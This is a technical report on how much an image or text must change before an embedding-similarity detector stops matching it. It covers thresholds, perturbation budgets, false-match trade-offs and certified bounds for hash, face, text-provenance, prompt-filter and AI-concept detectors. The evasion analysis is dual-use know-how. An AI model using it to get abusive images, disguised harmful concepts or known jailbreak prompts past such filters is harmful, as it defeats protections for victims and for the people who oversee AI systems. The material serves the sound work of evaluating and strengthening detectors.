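# Evading embedding-similarity detectors: how large a change is needed to cross the threshold

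## Similarity detectors, evasion and how a budget is measured

An embedding-similarity detector recognises copies and near-copies of items already on file. It uses an encoder, usually a neural network, to map each image or text to an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Engineers train the encoder so that two versions of the same photograph, or two phrasings of the same sentence, get embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, while the embeddings of unrelated items point elsewhere. The detector then only has to compare directions. To get a known item past the detector, someone has to change the item enough to turn its embedding away from the stored one. The size of that change roughly measures how much protection the detector gives.

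### One query from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads a photograph that a platform has removed before. The platform still holds the embedding of the removed picture, the reference. The new upload is the query. The encoder turns the query into a vector, and the program divides that vector by its own length, so that the result has length one and only its direction is left. The program then multiplies it entry by entry with a reference, also of length one, and adds up the products. The sum is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at a right angle. The program repeats this for every reference in the database, takes the highest value, and declares a match if that value reaches a threshold, τ. For one reference r and one query q, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, write the rule as

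match if s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ

where f is the encoder and s the similarity function.

Plenty of detectors use a distance instead, and then the inequality turns round, because a small distance means a match. For embeddings of length one the difference is cosmetic. The squared Euclidean distance between a and b is |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b, and both lengths are one, so

D = 2 − 2cos

which runs from 0 to 4. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of face-recognition models, treat two photographs as the same person when D is below a threshold, which for the public version of the ArcFace encoder is 1.432. That is a cosine of 0.284. (It looks low for a "match", but a threshold means little apart from the encoder it belongs to.) Other systems cut the embedding down to a string of bits and count how many differ; Sun and colleagues allowed 20% of the bits to differ in all eight systems they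 tested. People call compact signatures of this kind perceptual hashes. Some older ones, such as Meta's PDQ, come from hand-designed image transforms with no neural network involved, though the matching step is the same.

Platforms use such detectors to catch re-uploaded images. *Statement* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, recommends that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. The UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes* states that the aim is to stop repeat uploads while relying less on victims to report them. Face verification compares a new photograph with one on file, for instance at a border gate. For AI-generated text, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposes that a language model's provider store an embedding of everything the model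 writes and compare suspect text with those embeddings. Model developers search training data for benchmark questions, as in *IronLLM* (2026), because training on the questions inflates a model's score. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a filter that compares each incoming prompt with a database of known bad ones.

### False matches and misses

A false match (also called a collision when the detector uses hashes) is an unrelated query that the detector declares a match. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated queries that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of genuine copies that it misses. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, define both rates over the whole database, so an unrelated photograph counts as a false positive if it comes close enough to even one reference.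 If a single comparison wrongly reports a match once in a billion times, the false positive rate for a database of a million references can be as high as one in a thousand.

Lowering τ catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent material. For text, verbatim model output scores 1.0 and a paraphrase scores less, so a threshold loose enough to catch heavy paraphrases will also catch human writing that happens to resemble something the model once produced. For private messaging, Jain and colleagues estimate that thresholds loose enough to make their attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day. One way to choose τ is to calibrate it on ordinary traffic, as *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does for a detector that links each new prompt to the most similar earlier one.

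The trade-off gets worse when all the material comes from one field. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) found that cybersecurity texts tend to be highly similar to each other, which can inflate its estimates of how much benchmark material the training data contains. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a similar problem with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The search found many exact duplicates, but most of the other high-scoring hits were easier puzzles of the same kind, so the study used a language model to judge a sample of the hits. *IronLLM* counts a hit as contamination only if the hit also tests the same thing as the benchmark question.

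An evasion budget needs to be reported with the false positive rate at the same τ, because a detector that matches everything is impossible to evade but useless. C-PDQ, one of the eight hashes that Sun and colleagues tested, matched all 2,000 unrelated pairs, and no attack on it succeeded once they added their defence.

### Evasion as a minimisation problem

Evasion means changing a query that should match so that it no longer does. It is a false negative that somebody produces on purpose. (Papers on face recognition call it dodging, and call the reverse, getting a match with someone else's face, impersonation.) Start from a query q that matches r and look for the change δ that solves

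minimise size(δ)

subject to s(f(r), f(q + δ)) < τ, with q + δ still valid and usable.

The smallest size that works is the minimum perturbation for that query. An altered image is valid if every pixel stays within its allowed range. Usability is harder to define because there is no formula for whether a photograph still shows the same thing or a text still has the same meaning, so researchers use the size of the change as a proxy for the damage. Jain and colleagues also point out that the constraint covers only one reference, so the altered image may still be close enough to another item in the database to trigger a match.

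The second form of the problem fixes a perturbation budget ε in advance and asks whether an attack can cross the threshold without exceeding it. The attack success rate is the share of inputs for which it can. As Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttackBench*, the two forms are linked because the median of the smallest successful changes is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, and plotting the success rate against ε gives the whole curve. Yang and colleagues find the smallest change by binary search, rerunning a fixed-budget attack with larger or smaller budgets until they have the smallest one at which it works. Sun and colleagues count a success only if the unaltered query matched; without that condition, the detector's ordinary misses would count as successful attacks.

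Any such number also depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge. He either works from the system's answers to queries, which may be numerical scores or only decisions, or builds the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Black-box attackers can therefore differ widely in how much they learn from the system. Jain and colleagues, for example, call their main attacker black-box, even though the scanning software would run on his own phone and let him obtain the complete hash of as many images as he likes, which is far more information than a yes-or-no decision.

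An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. NIST asks for strong adaptive attacks when testing any defence, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them.

### Units

A digital image is a list of n values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The ℓ2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It grows with the size of the image, so raw ℓ2 figures for a thumbnail and a large photograph are not comparable. Dividing by √n gives the root-mean-square change per value, and if the values run from 0 to 1, multiplying by 255 turns that into grey levels, the steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. (For a colour image n has to count values. Counting pixels instead makes the answer too large by a factor of √3.)

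Sun and colleagues worked with images of 512 × 512 pixels in three channels, so n is 786,432 and √n is about 887. They capped their attacks at ℓ2 norms of 40, 90 and 180, and their defence came with a guarantee out to about 0.3. Converted, those four figures are:

| ℓ2 norm | Root-mean-square change (0 to 1 scale) | In grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.045 | 11.5 |
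| 90 | 0.101 | 25.9 |
| 180 | 0.203 | 51.8 |

The everyday image transformations used by Sun and colleagues include random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, a little less than the smallest attack budget. On a face crop of 112 × 112 pixels, the same 11.5 grey levels would give an ℓ2 norm of less than 9.

The ℓ2 norm doesn't show how a change is spread across the image. On the 512 × 512 images, a norm of 40 could mean a change of 11.5 grey levels to every value, or a square of about 23 × 23 pixels flipped from black to white with the rest of the image untouched. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a small ℓ∞ budget rules out the second kind. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 grey levels, which limits the ℓ2 norm to about 28 on these images.

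Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes many pixel values, so the change has a large norm. Crops and rotations have the same problem, and researchers usually test them separately.

NIST names two difficulties with altering text. The domain is discrete, so a letter, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly, and the altered text has to keep its meaning. Changes are usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The same count can be made with whole words. Edit distance is a cruder proxy for usability than the norms used for images. Changing "the bridge is now safe" to "the bridge is not safe" reverses the meaning with one edit, while a faithful paraphrase may take fifty.

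### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

An attack that crosses the threshold gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation for that query. If it succeeds with a change of size 5, the minimum is at most 5, though there may be a smaller change that the attack did not find. A failed attack gives no bound, since the search may have been poor. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which treats attacks as heuristics for finding the minimum, reports that the attacks of its day "sometimes drastically overestimate" it.

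A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a certified radius can alter the detector's decision, so the radius is a lower bound on the change needed. A larger change may or may not alter the decision. The true minimum therefore lies between the certified radius and the smallest change shown to work.

For a small enough network, that interval can be narrowed almost to zero. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* for a classifier of handwritten digits with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The threshold there is a change of label, but the same reasoning applies to a similarity detector. They started with zero as the lower end and the size of the change found by a strong attack as the upper end, then used a verification program to check whether any smaller change, up to a given size, would work. They raised the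 lower end when the program proved that none would, reduced the upper end when it found a counterexample, and repeated this until the gap was below 0.001. With changes measured in ℓ∞, the attack was within about 12% of the true minimum on average. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because the attack had settled into a local minimum. Many of the searches ran out of time even on this small network. Verification methods at the time could handle only a few hundred nodes, and the ArcFace encoder has 43.8 million weights.

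For large networks, then, the upper bound on the smallest change needed depends on the quality of the attacks, which varies. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations against image classifiers and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. Some contained programming errors. For each image, they therefore keep the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. They call this an "empirical lower bound", which is confusing because it is the lowest of many upper bounds, and a later attack may find a smaller change.

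The interval can be very wide. At the cap of 180, the white-box attacks of Sun and colleagues still got past their defence for 30.8% of the image pairs. For a typical pair in that group, the minimum perturbation lies between 0.3 and 180, a factor of 600. In grey levels, the range is from a tenth of a level to about fifty levels. For the pairs on which even the largest attack failed, the experiment gives no upper bound.

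## How far an embedding must turn to fall below the threshold

Once an encoder has produced its vector, simple geometry on a sphere gives the exact smallest turn that takes the embedding out of the match region. Whether a real image or text can be made to produce that turn depends on the encoder. For images, nobody can yet compute the smallest pixel change that gets past a large encoder.

### The cap around a reference

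Embeddings scaled to length one lie on the surface of a sphere of radius one, where angles follow the same rules as on a globe, even in 512 dimensions. If the reference r is at the north pole, the queries that match it lie within an angle of arccos τ from the pole. They form a round cap, like the region north of a line of latitude. A threshold τ of 0.80 gives a cap with a radius of 36.9°, and a threshold of 0 gives the whole northern hemisphere. The 15 face-recognition models that Yang and colleagues benchmarked have thresholds that correspond to caps with radii of 63° to 81°.

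A query with similarity s lies arccos s from the pole. The shortest way out of the cap is due south, directly away from the reference, and the required turn is

Δ = arccos τ − arccos s

Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the reason why no other route is shorter. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality. The angle from the reference to the altered query can't exceed the angle from the reference to the original query plus the angle through which the query turned. After any turn smaller than Δ, then, the altered query is still inside the cap. Schubert also writes the rule in terms of similarities. If c is the cosine between the original query and the altered one, the new similarity to the reference is at least

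s·c − √((1 − s²)(1 − c²))

and a query that moves due south ends up with exactly this value.

Take a lightly edited copy with s = 0.95 and a detector with τ = 0.80. The copy starts 18.2° from the reference and the edge of the cap is at 36.9°, so Δ is about 18.7°. The straight-line distance between the old and new positions on the sphere is 2 sin(Δ/2), or 0.324. An attacker who could add a vector directly to the embedding would need slightly less, because the program rescales the result to length one and he doesn't have to land on the sphere himself. Before rescaling, the match region is a cone with its tip at the origin. The shortest path from the query to the surface of the cone meets that surface at a right angle and has length sin Δ, here 0.320. (If the embedding does not have length one, multiply by its length.)

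The difference s − τ is a poor measure of how far an embedding must turn. A drop of 0.15 in similarity takes a turn of 31.8° from 1.00 to 0.85, 18.7° from 0.95 to 0.80, and only 9.5° from 0.50 to 0.35. As Schubert notes, the common "cosine distance", 1 minus the cosine, violates the triangle inequality, so two such distances can't be added to bound a third. Straight-line distances satisfy the inequality but give a weaker bound. For the drop from 0.95 to 0.80, they guarantee that the query must move at least 0.316, but the true minimum is 0.324.

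### The best direction compared with a random one

We can measure how much the attacker gains from knowing which direction to push by comparing him with someone who adds a vector of length ρ in a random direction.

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes this long-known fact precise. In d dimensions, the probability that the angle between two random vectors differs from 90° by more than ε is at most a constant times √d · (cos ε)^(d−2), which shrinks exponentially as d grows. When d = 512, the angle typically differs from 90° by about 2.5°.

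So the random vector leaves the product of query and reference at about s, while the length of the query grows from 1 to √(1 + ρ²). After rescaling, the similarity is

s / √(1 + ρ²)

and it reaches τ when ρ = √(s²/τ² − 1). For s = 0.95 and τ = 0.80 that is 0.64, twice the length the best direction needs. The table gives the figures for other starting points with the same threshold.

| Starting similarity | Required turn | Length added, best direction | Length added, random direction | Ratio |
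| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 36.9° | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 18.7° | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 11.0° | 0.19 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| 0.85 | 5.1° | 0.089 | 0.36 | 4.1 |
| 0.81 | 1.0° | 0.017 | 0.16 | 9.4 |

When the embedding is an exact copy of the reference, every direction of turn leads away from the reference equally fast, so knowing the reference gives an attacker almost no advantage over adding a random vector. Both attackers turn the embedding by 36.9°, and the directed attacker's vector is shorter by a factor of 1.25 because it points slightly against the original embedding. When the embedding already differs from the reference, one direction of turn leads directly away from it and hundreds lead sideways, so a random step goes nearly all sideways. A sideways step lowers the similarity in proportion to the square of its length, whereas a step directly away lowers it in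 direct proportion. Close to the threshold, dividing the margin s − τ by 100 therefore divides the length of the directed attacker's step by about 100 and the random attacker's by only 10.

The formula for a random direction gives the average change needed, but close to the threshold the amount varies noticeably with the random vector drawn. In 512 dimensions, a query with a similarity of 0.81 needs a change of about 0.16 on average. If the random vector points slightly away from the embedding the query is compared with, by one standard deviation, 0.13 is enough. If it points towards that embedding by the same amount, the query needs 0.19. For a query at 0.95, a tilt of this size hardly changes the result.

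On the sphere, an embedding that starts well above the threshold has to move about half as far in the best direction as in a random one to fall below it. If it starts just above the threshold, it has to move about a tenth as far. If a carefully chosen change to an image can be 50 times smaller than the random noise needed to cross from well above the threshold, the sphere's geometry explains only a factor of about two. The rest must come from the encoder, which stretches some input changes far more than others.

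### What a wider cap costs

Lowering the threshold τ forces an attacker to turn the embedding further, but it can also add false matches. If the encoder spreads unrelated items evenly over the sphere, the expected number of extra false matches can be calculated exactly from the geometry.

Under an even spread, the angle between an unrelated query and a reference has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), as Cai and colleagues set out. The corresponding similarity has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, and in high dimensions it closely follows a normal curve. For d = 512 the standard deviation is 0.044. A threshold of 0.20 lies about 4.5 standard deviations out, and the normal curve puts the chance of a false match at about 3 in a million per reference. A detector with a million references would then make about three false matches for every innocent query. The exact density gives slightly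 lower numbers:

| Threshold | Radius of the cap | Expected false matches per innocent query, one million references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 75.5° | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | 78.5° | 2.5 |
| 0.15 | 81.4° | 330 |
| 0.10 | 84.3° | 12,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.15 forces the attacker to turn the embedding another 2.9° but multiplies false matches by about 130, a very poor trade-off for the defender. With real encoders, the trade-off becomes this poor at much higher thresholds than in the table. If real encoders spread embeddings evenly in 512 dimensions, a detector could set its threshold at 0.25, flag only one innocent query in 200, and force an attacker to turn an exact copy by at least 75°. A threshold of 0.80 would be far stricter than necessary, with about a one in 10^115 chance of a false match per reference.

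### Real embeddings crowd together

Embeddings favour some directions over others. This property is called anisotropy, and researchers have measured how strong it is.

The best-known measurements are by Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, who took the vectors that three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, assign to words inside sentences. For each layer of each model he drew 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged their similarities. An even spread would give an average of zero. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, which means that the vectors for all words occupy a narrow cone. *Anisotropy* is not confined to text, either. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compared the average similarities in Transformer models for several kinds of data with what random vectors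 of the same dimension would produce, and found the observed levels very unlikely under an even spread. (For 512 dimensions, 95% of random pairs would fall below 0.07.)

If unrelated items have an average similarity of 0.6, a threshold of 0.20 matches practically everything. The threshold τ should therefore be judged by how many standard deviations it lies above the mean for unrelated items, and both the mean and the standard deviation have to come from the data. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025), a paper on searching large vector databases, derives the general result that the similarities between one query and a whole collection tend to a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the collection. Suppose the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The defender then has to raise τ to 0.83 to restore a rate of about 3 false matches in a million.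 This shrinks the cap from 78° to 34°, and reduces the turn an exact copy needs to fall below the threshold by the same amount.

Some of that loss is only apparent. Suppose that all the embeddings share a vector that accounts for 0.6 of their squared length, and that only the remaining 0.4 differs from item to item. If the engineer subtracts the shared vector and rescales what is left, the similarity of 0.83 becomes 0.575 and the cap widens from 34° to 55°. The same pairs still match, so the same altered images escape. The angle depends on both the encoder and how its vectors are prepared, so it can't be used to rank two encoders by how hard they are to evade.

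Subtracting the common vector doesn't cure the other kind of unevenness, where the individual parts vary a lot along some directions and barely at all along others. The damage can be summed up in an effective dimension, often called the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal directions, it is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

which equals d when all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as a single direction takes over. The reason it matters here is short. For two unrelated vectors centred on zero, the average squared product is λ₁² + … + λ_d², and each has a squared length of about λ₁ + … + λ_d. The variance of their cosine is therefore roughly 1/PR where an even spread would give 1/d. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) arrives at an effective dimension of this kind in a quite different field, as the right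 replacement for the nominal dimension when random directions follow a stretched distribution.

The formula is accurate for word vectors in the one case where the answer is known from theory. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) took 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, subtracted their mean and rescaled them so that every direction had the same variance. Over 10,000 random pairs, 1 divided by the variance of the similarity was 309.7, close to the expected 300. The paper adds that without the rescaling the variance should be larger, and that its inverse is then the effective dimension.

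The strongest objection to applying Ethayarajh's numbers to detectors is that GPT-2 was not trained to keep unrelated items apart. Training embeddings to spread evenly helps, but only partly. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) examined an image encoder trained with SIGReg, a penalty that pushes its 64-dimensional embeddings towards equal variance in all directions. On 10,000 validation images, the participation ratio was 22.6 after 40 passes through the training data and about 40 after 200. If the similarities average zero, these ratios imply that their standard deviations are 0.21 and 0.16, compared with 0.125 for a perfectly even spread.

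An effective dimension of 128 in the 512-dimensional detector would double the standard deviation to 0.088. A threshold of 0.20 would then produce about 12,000 false matches per innocent query against a million references. Bringing that back to three would require τ = 0.40, which would narrow the cap from 78° to 66°.

Even with this correction, the estimated rate of false matches is probably too low. False matches come from the far tail of the distribution, four or five standard deviations out, where a normal approximation is least reliable. Real collections contain clusters, such as cybersecurity texts that all resemble each other, and a cluster puts many more pairs into the tail than its effect on the variance would suggest. The geometry explains why a wider cap produces so many more false matches, but finding the actual rate at a given threshold requires running innocent queries through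 the detector.

### More than one reference

With a database of references, the match region is a union of caps, one around each reference, and the attacker must move the embedding outside all of them. How much farther the embedding must turn depends on where the other caps lie.

Unrelated references do very little to prevent evasion. If a million references are spread evenly in 512 dimensions and τ = 0.80, only about 27 of their 500 billion pairs would have overlapping caps, so a query that leaves one cap almost always leaves the union of all caps. With much wider caps, the altered query may well land in an unrelated reference's cap, a possibility that Jain and colleagues raised. At τ = 0.20, the chance is about 92%. But an innocent query has the same chance of being flagged, so the defender catches more altered queries only by accepting more false matches.

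References that lie close together, such as the embeddings of several versions of one photograph, are far more useful. Suppose two references are 30° apart, each with a cap of 36.9°, and a query lies halfway between them, 15° from each. With only one of the references on file, the attacker needs to turn the query by 21.9°. With both, moving directly away from one takes the query deeper into the other's cap, and the nearest exit is sideways, where the edges of the two caps meet, at 34.1°. A random direction also leads out after 34.1°, so the second reference removes the advantage of choosing a direction, at least as measured in degrees. It at most doubles the number of false matches. Widening a single cap by the same 12.2° would mean lowering the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.66, which can increase false matches by much more than that. The benefit depends on the query lying between the references.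 If it lies on the outer side of one of them, the second reference may not help at all.

### When the attacker submits the embedding itself

An attacker normally controls an image or a text and can change its embedding only through the encoder. *Detecting Malicious Concepts Without Image Generation in AI-Generated Content (AIGC)* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the attacker can change the embedding directly. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion can turn a few pictures of a person, object or style into a small "concept file", which consists mainly of one or more embedding vectors, and share it on platforms such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads the file can generate new pictures of that subject. Some uploaders disguise violent or sexual concepts with harmless descriptions and sample images.

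Concept QuickLook checks the file without generating any pictures, which takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with 15 to generate a picture. One of its checks compares the uploaded vector with a set of confirmed concepts and declares a match if the nearest is close enough, so the matching region is a union of caps. By default, the cut-off is the 95th percentile of the distances between harmless concepts of the same class, so about one such pair in twenty falls outside the cap even without an attack. Another check uses a trained network to predict the concept's class, and the region it accepts can have any shape.

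To test evasion, Xu and colleagues added a vector δ to the embedding, limited its ℓ2 norm to ε, and gradually raised ε. They tried random noise and a single step along the gradient, the direction in which the detector's output changes fastest. Both kinds of check were stable at small ε and declined gradually as ε grew. The baseline, a plain nearest-neighbour search, declined faster. The paper plots these results but doesn't state in the text a value of ε at which detection fails.

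The paper calls this a stress test rather than a full adaptive attack, which is fair. For a single cap, one gradient step is nearly the best attack, because it moves directly away from the cap's centre. In the example with s = 0.95 and τ = 0.80, a step of length tan Δ = 0.338 crosses the threshold, and the shortest change that does so has length 0.320. For a trained network with a curved boundary, one step may be much less effective than the best attack. The test is therefore likely to be close to full strength against the nearest-neighbour baseline and weaker against QuickLook, which may explain part of QuickLook's apparent advantage.

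There are two other reasons for caution. First, for concept matching without any attack, the paper reports an accuracy of 97.8%, a false positive rate of 11.3% and a false negative rate of 20.1%. These figures can't all describe the same yes-or-no decisions, because a detector with those two error rates would be wrong at least 11% of the time. Presumably the accuracy measures something else, such as how often the predicted class is correct. Second, the experiment tests only the detector. Xu and colleagues assume that a small δ leaves the concept more or less intact, but they report no pictures generated from the altered files. An embedding that has turned far enough to escape detection may no longer produce the forbidden picture, in which case evading the detector would not help the attacker.

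## How the encoder turns small input changes into large turns

The encoder responds strongly to some patterns of pixel change and not at all to most others. This gives a directed attacker a larger advantage over a random one than the sphere's geometry does. The estimates below are this report's own derivations unless a source is named. They apply to images, since text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

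### The Jacobian and its singular values

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values. Suppose the encoder turns them into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to length one. The Jacobian, J, is a table with 512 rows and 150,528 columns, and each entry is the rate at which one number of the embedding changes as one input value rises. A small change δ to the image moves the embedding by approximately Jδ.

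Because the embedding has a fixed length, it can only move at right angles to itself, which leaves 511 independent directions. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, pairs each of these directions with one pattern of pixel changes. If the response stayed linear, adding the first pattern at an ℓ2 norm of 1 would turn the embedding by σ₁ radians (a radian is about 57°), the most that any pattern of that norm could turn it. The second pattern would turn it by σ₂, and so on down to σ₅₁₁. The other 150,017 dimensions of the input space have no effect in this linear approximation.

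### When the query already differs from the reference

The similarity to the reference r responds to a pixel change through the gradient g = Jᵀr, which lists how fast the similarity rises with each input value. A change of norm ε against the gradient lowers the similarity by about ε‖g‖, so the attacker's budget is roughly

ε ≈ (s − τ) / ‖g‖

With s = 0.95 and τ = 0.80 again, and a gradient of length 0.1, the estimate is 1.5, or about one grey level per value at this image size. This is too high because the cosine falls faster as the angle opens from 18.2° to 36.9°, which a gradient measured at the start does not account for. If the embedding keeps turning at its initial rate, the budget is Δ·sin θ/‖g‖, or 1.0, where θ is the starting angle and Δ is the increase in angle in radians. The two formulas agree when the starting similarity is close to the threshold.

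The length of the gradient is sin θ times the encoder's sensitivity in the direction directly away from the reference, so the gradient shrinks as the query approaches the reference.

### When the query is an exact copy

At an exact copy the similarity is 1, which is its maximum, and the gradient is zero. (A robustness test that takes one gradient step from an exact copy therefore goes nowhere, and the detector looks perfect.) The similarity still falls, but with the square of the change. The embedding has moved by about Jδ, and its squared distance from the reference is 2 − 2cos, so

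1 − cos ≈ ½‖Jδ‖²

For a given norm, the pattern belonging to σ₁ makes the right-hand side largest. It turns the embedding by about σ₁ε radians, and the query has to turn by arccos τ to get out of the cap. The budget is therefore roughly

ε ≈ arccos τ / σ₁

or 0.64/σ₁ for a threshold of 0.80. Only the largest singular value matters here. An encoder could be very stable against 510 patterns and still be easy to evade with the remaining one.

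### Directed changes against random noise

Random noise of norm ε spreads itself evenly over all n input dimensions, so its squared component along any one pattern averages ε²/n. Adding up the responses gives an average squared movement of ε²‖J‖_F²/n, where the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. For an exact copy, random noise must then be larger than the best directed change by a factor of

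σ₁√n / ‖J‖_F

The factor depends on how evenly the encoder spreads its sensitivity. Suppose the best directed change has a norm of 1, which is 0.66 grey levels per value:

| Singular values | Random noise ÷ best change | Noise needed, in grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 511 equal | 17 | 11 |
| 10 equal, the rest negligible | 123 | 81 |
| 1, the rest negligible | 388 | 255 |

The first row gives a lower limit. To first order, no encoder with a 512-dimensional embedding and 150,528 inputs can bring the factor below 17, or below 8.6 if the input is a face crop of 112 × 112 pixels. When the query already differs from the reference, this factor is multiplied by the directed change's advantage on the sphere. With 511 equal singular values, s = 0.95 and τ = 0.80, noise has to be about 30 times as large as the directed change.

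Real encoders differ a lot in how steeply their singular values decline. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) plots the singular values of several image encoders' Jacobians. Those of Barlow Twins, whose training encourages uncorrelated outputs, decline slowly. Those of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE decline steeply, so a few patterns dominate. If that also holds once the embeddings are scaled to length one, these three are closer to the second row of the table than the first. The size of the best attack depends only on σ₁, so a steep decline doesn't by itself make that attack smaller, but it does make tolerance of random noise a worse guide to its size.

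An older result covers classifiers, which assign labels instead of measuring similarity. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that random noise must be about √n times as large as the smallest change that alters the label, provided the boundary between the two labels is nearly flat. In their ImageNet example, √n was about 400. This is the last row of the table, because only one direction leads across a nearly flat boundary, whereas an exact copy can leave its cap in any of 511 directions.

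Fawzi and colleagues also analyzed an attacker who can search only a random subspace with m of the n dimensions. The smallest change that works in the subspace is about √(n/m) times the smallest that works in the full space, so an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large. They tested this prediction on several networks, using 1,000 images for each. On the two ImageNet networks, the average ratio was within 4% of the prediction for subspaces down to 1% of the dimensions.

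There is less evidence for fully random noise, where m = 1. The numerical checks stop at subspaces with 1% of the input dimensions, and below that there are only pictures of single examples. The curvature condition also becomes very strict. With 150,528 inputs, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 750,000 times the smallest successful change. By the paper's rough estimate of curvature, from two-dimensional slices, the condition holds for subspaces with about a thousandth of the dimensions. The factor of 400 is plausible, but the experiments support a factor of 10 much more firmly.

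### The ℓ∞ estimate, and where straight lines fail

If the attacker may change every value by at most ε, his best linear move is to change each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the similarity. The drop is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, so for a query that already differs from the reference

ε∞ ≈ (s − τ) / ‖g‖₁

If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, this is about 1.25 times the root-mean-square size of the best ℓ2 change. The ratio is much larger when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. For an exact copy, the largest ‖Jδ‖₂ over all δ with entries between −1 and 1 replaces σ₁. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) describes a numerical method for computing such maxima for any pair of norms, and proposes the largest value as a measure of a network's robustness.

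These estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds on the true minimum. The Jacobian is computed for one image and changes as the attacker edits it. Attackers recompute the gradient as they go, so they may cross the threshold with a smaller change than the straight-line path requires, or they may find that a steep initial response soon flattens out. An encoder can also be saturated, meaning that its internal units are at a level where small changes have almost no effect. The gradient is then close to zero and the formula gives an enormous budget, even though a moderate change would push the units out of the flat region and succeed.

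Limits on pixel values help the defender. A white pixel can't become brighter, so over an overexposed sky the attacker loses half of the changes he wants to make. Rounding also matters when the estimated change is below one grey level, because the file stores only whole levels. The attacker can still change some values by a full level and leave the others alone.

### A guarantee from the Lipschitz constant

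To prove that no small change works, one needs the encoder's steepest response anywhere, because the attacker can move to other images. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images x and x′, where z(x) is the scaled embedding. Evasion takes a turn of at least Δ, or a straight-line distance of 2 sin(Δ/2), so the change to the image must satisfy

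‖δ‖ ≥ 2 sin(Δ/2) / L

For τ = 0.80, this is 0.324/L when the query starts at 0.95 and 0.632/L when it is an exact copy. Adding references to the database can't weaken the guarantee, because the query must still leave this cap. A slightly stronger guarantee is Δ/L. As the image moves in a straight line from the original to the altered version, its embedding traces a path on the sphere of length at most L‖δ‖, and a path must have length at least Δ to leave the cap. For an exact copy, Δ/L is the earlier estimate with the σ₁ of one image replaced by the largest σ₁ of any image.

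In *RetrievalGuard*, Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) derive a similar guarantee for image search, where the system returns the nearest stored item instead of applying a threshold. Their margin d is the distance from the query to the nearest wrong item minus the distance to the nearest right one, and no change smaller than d/(2L) can make a wrong item the nearest. The bound includes a factor of 2 because moving the query can bring the wrong item closer and push the right one away at the same time. A detector's threshold is fixed, so its bound doesn't need this factor.

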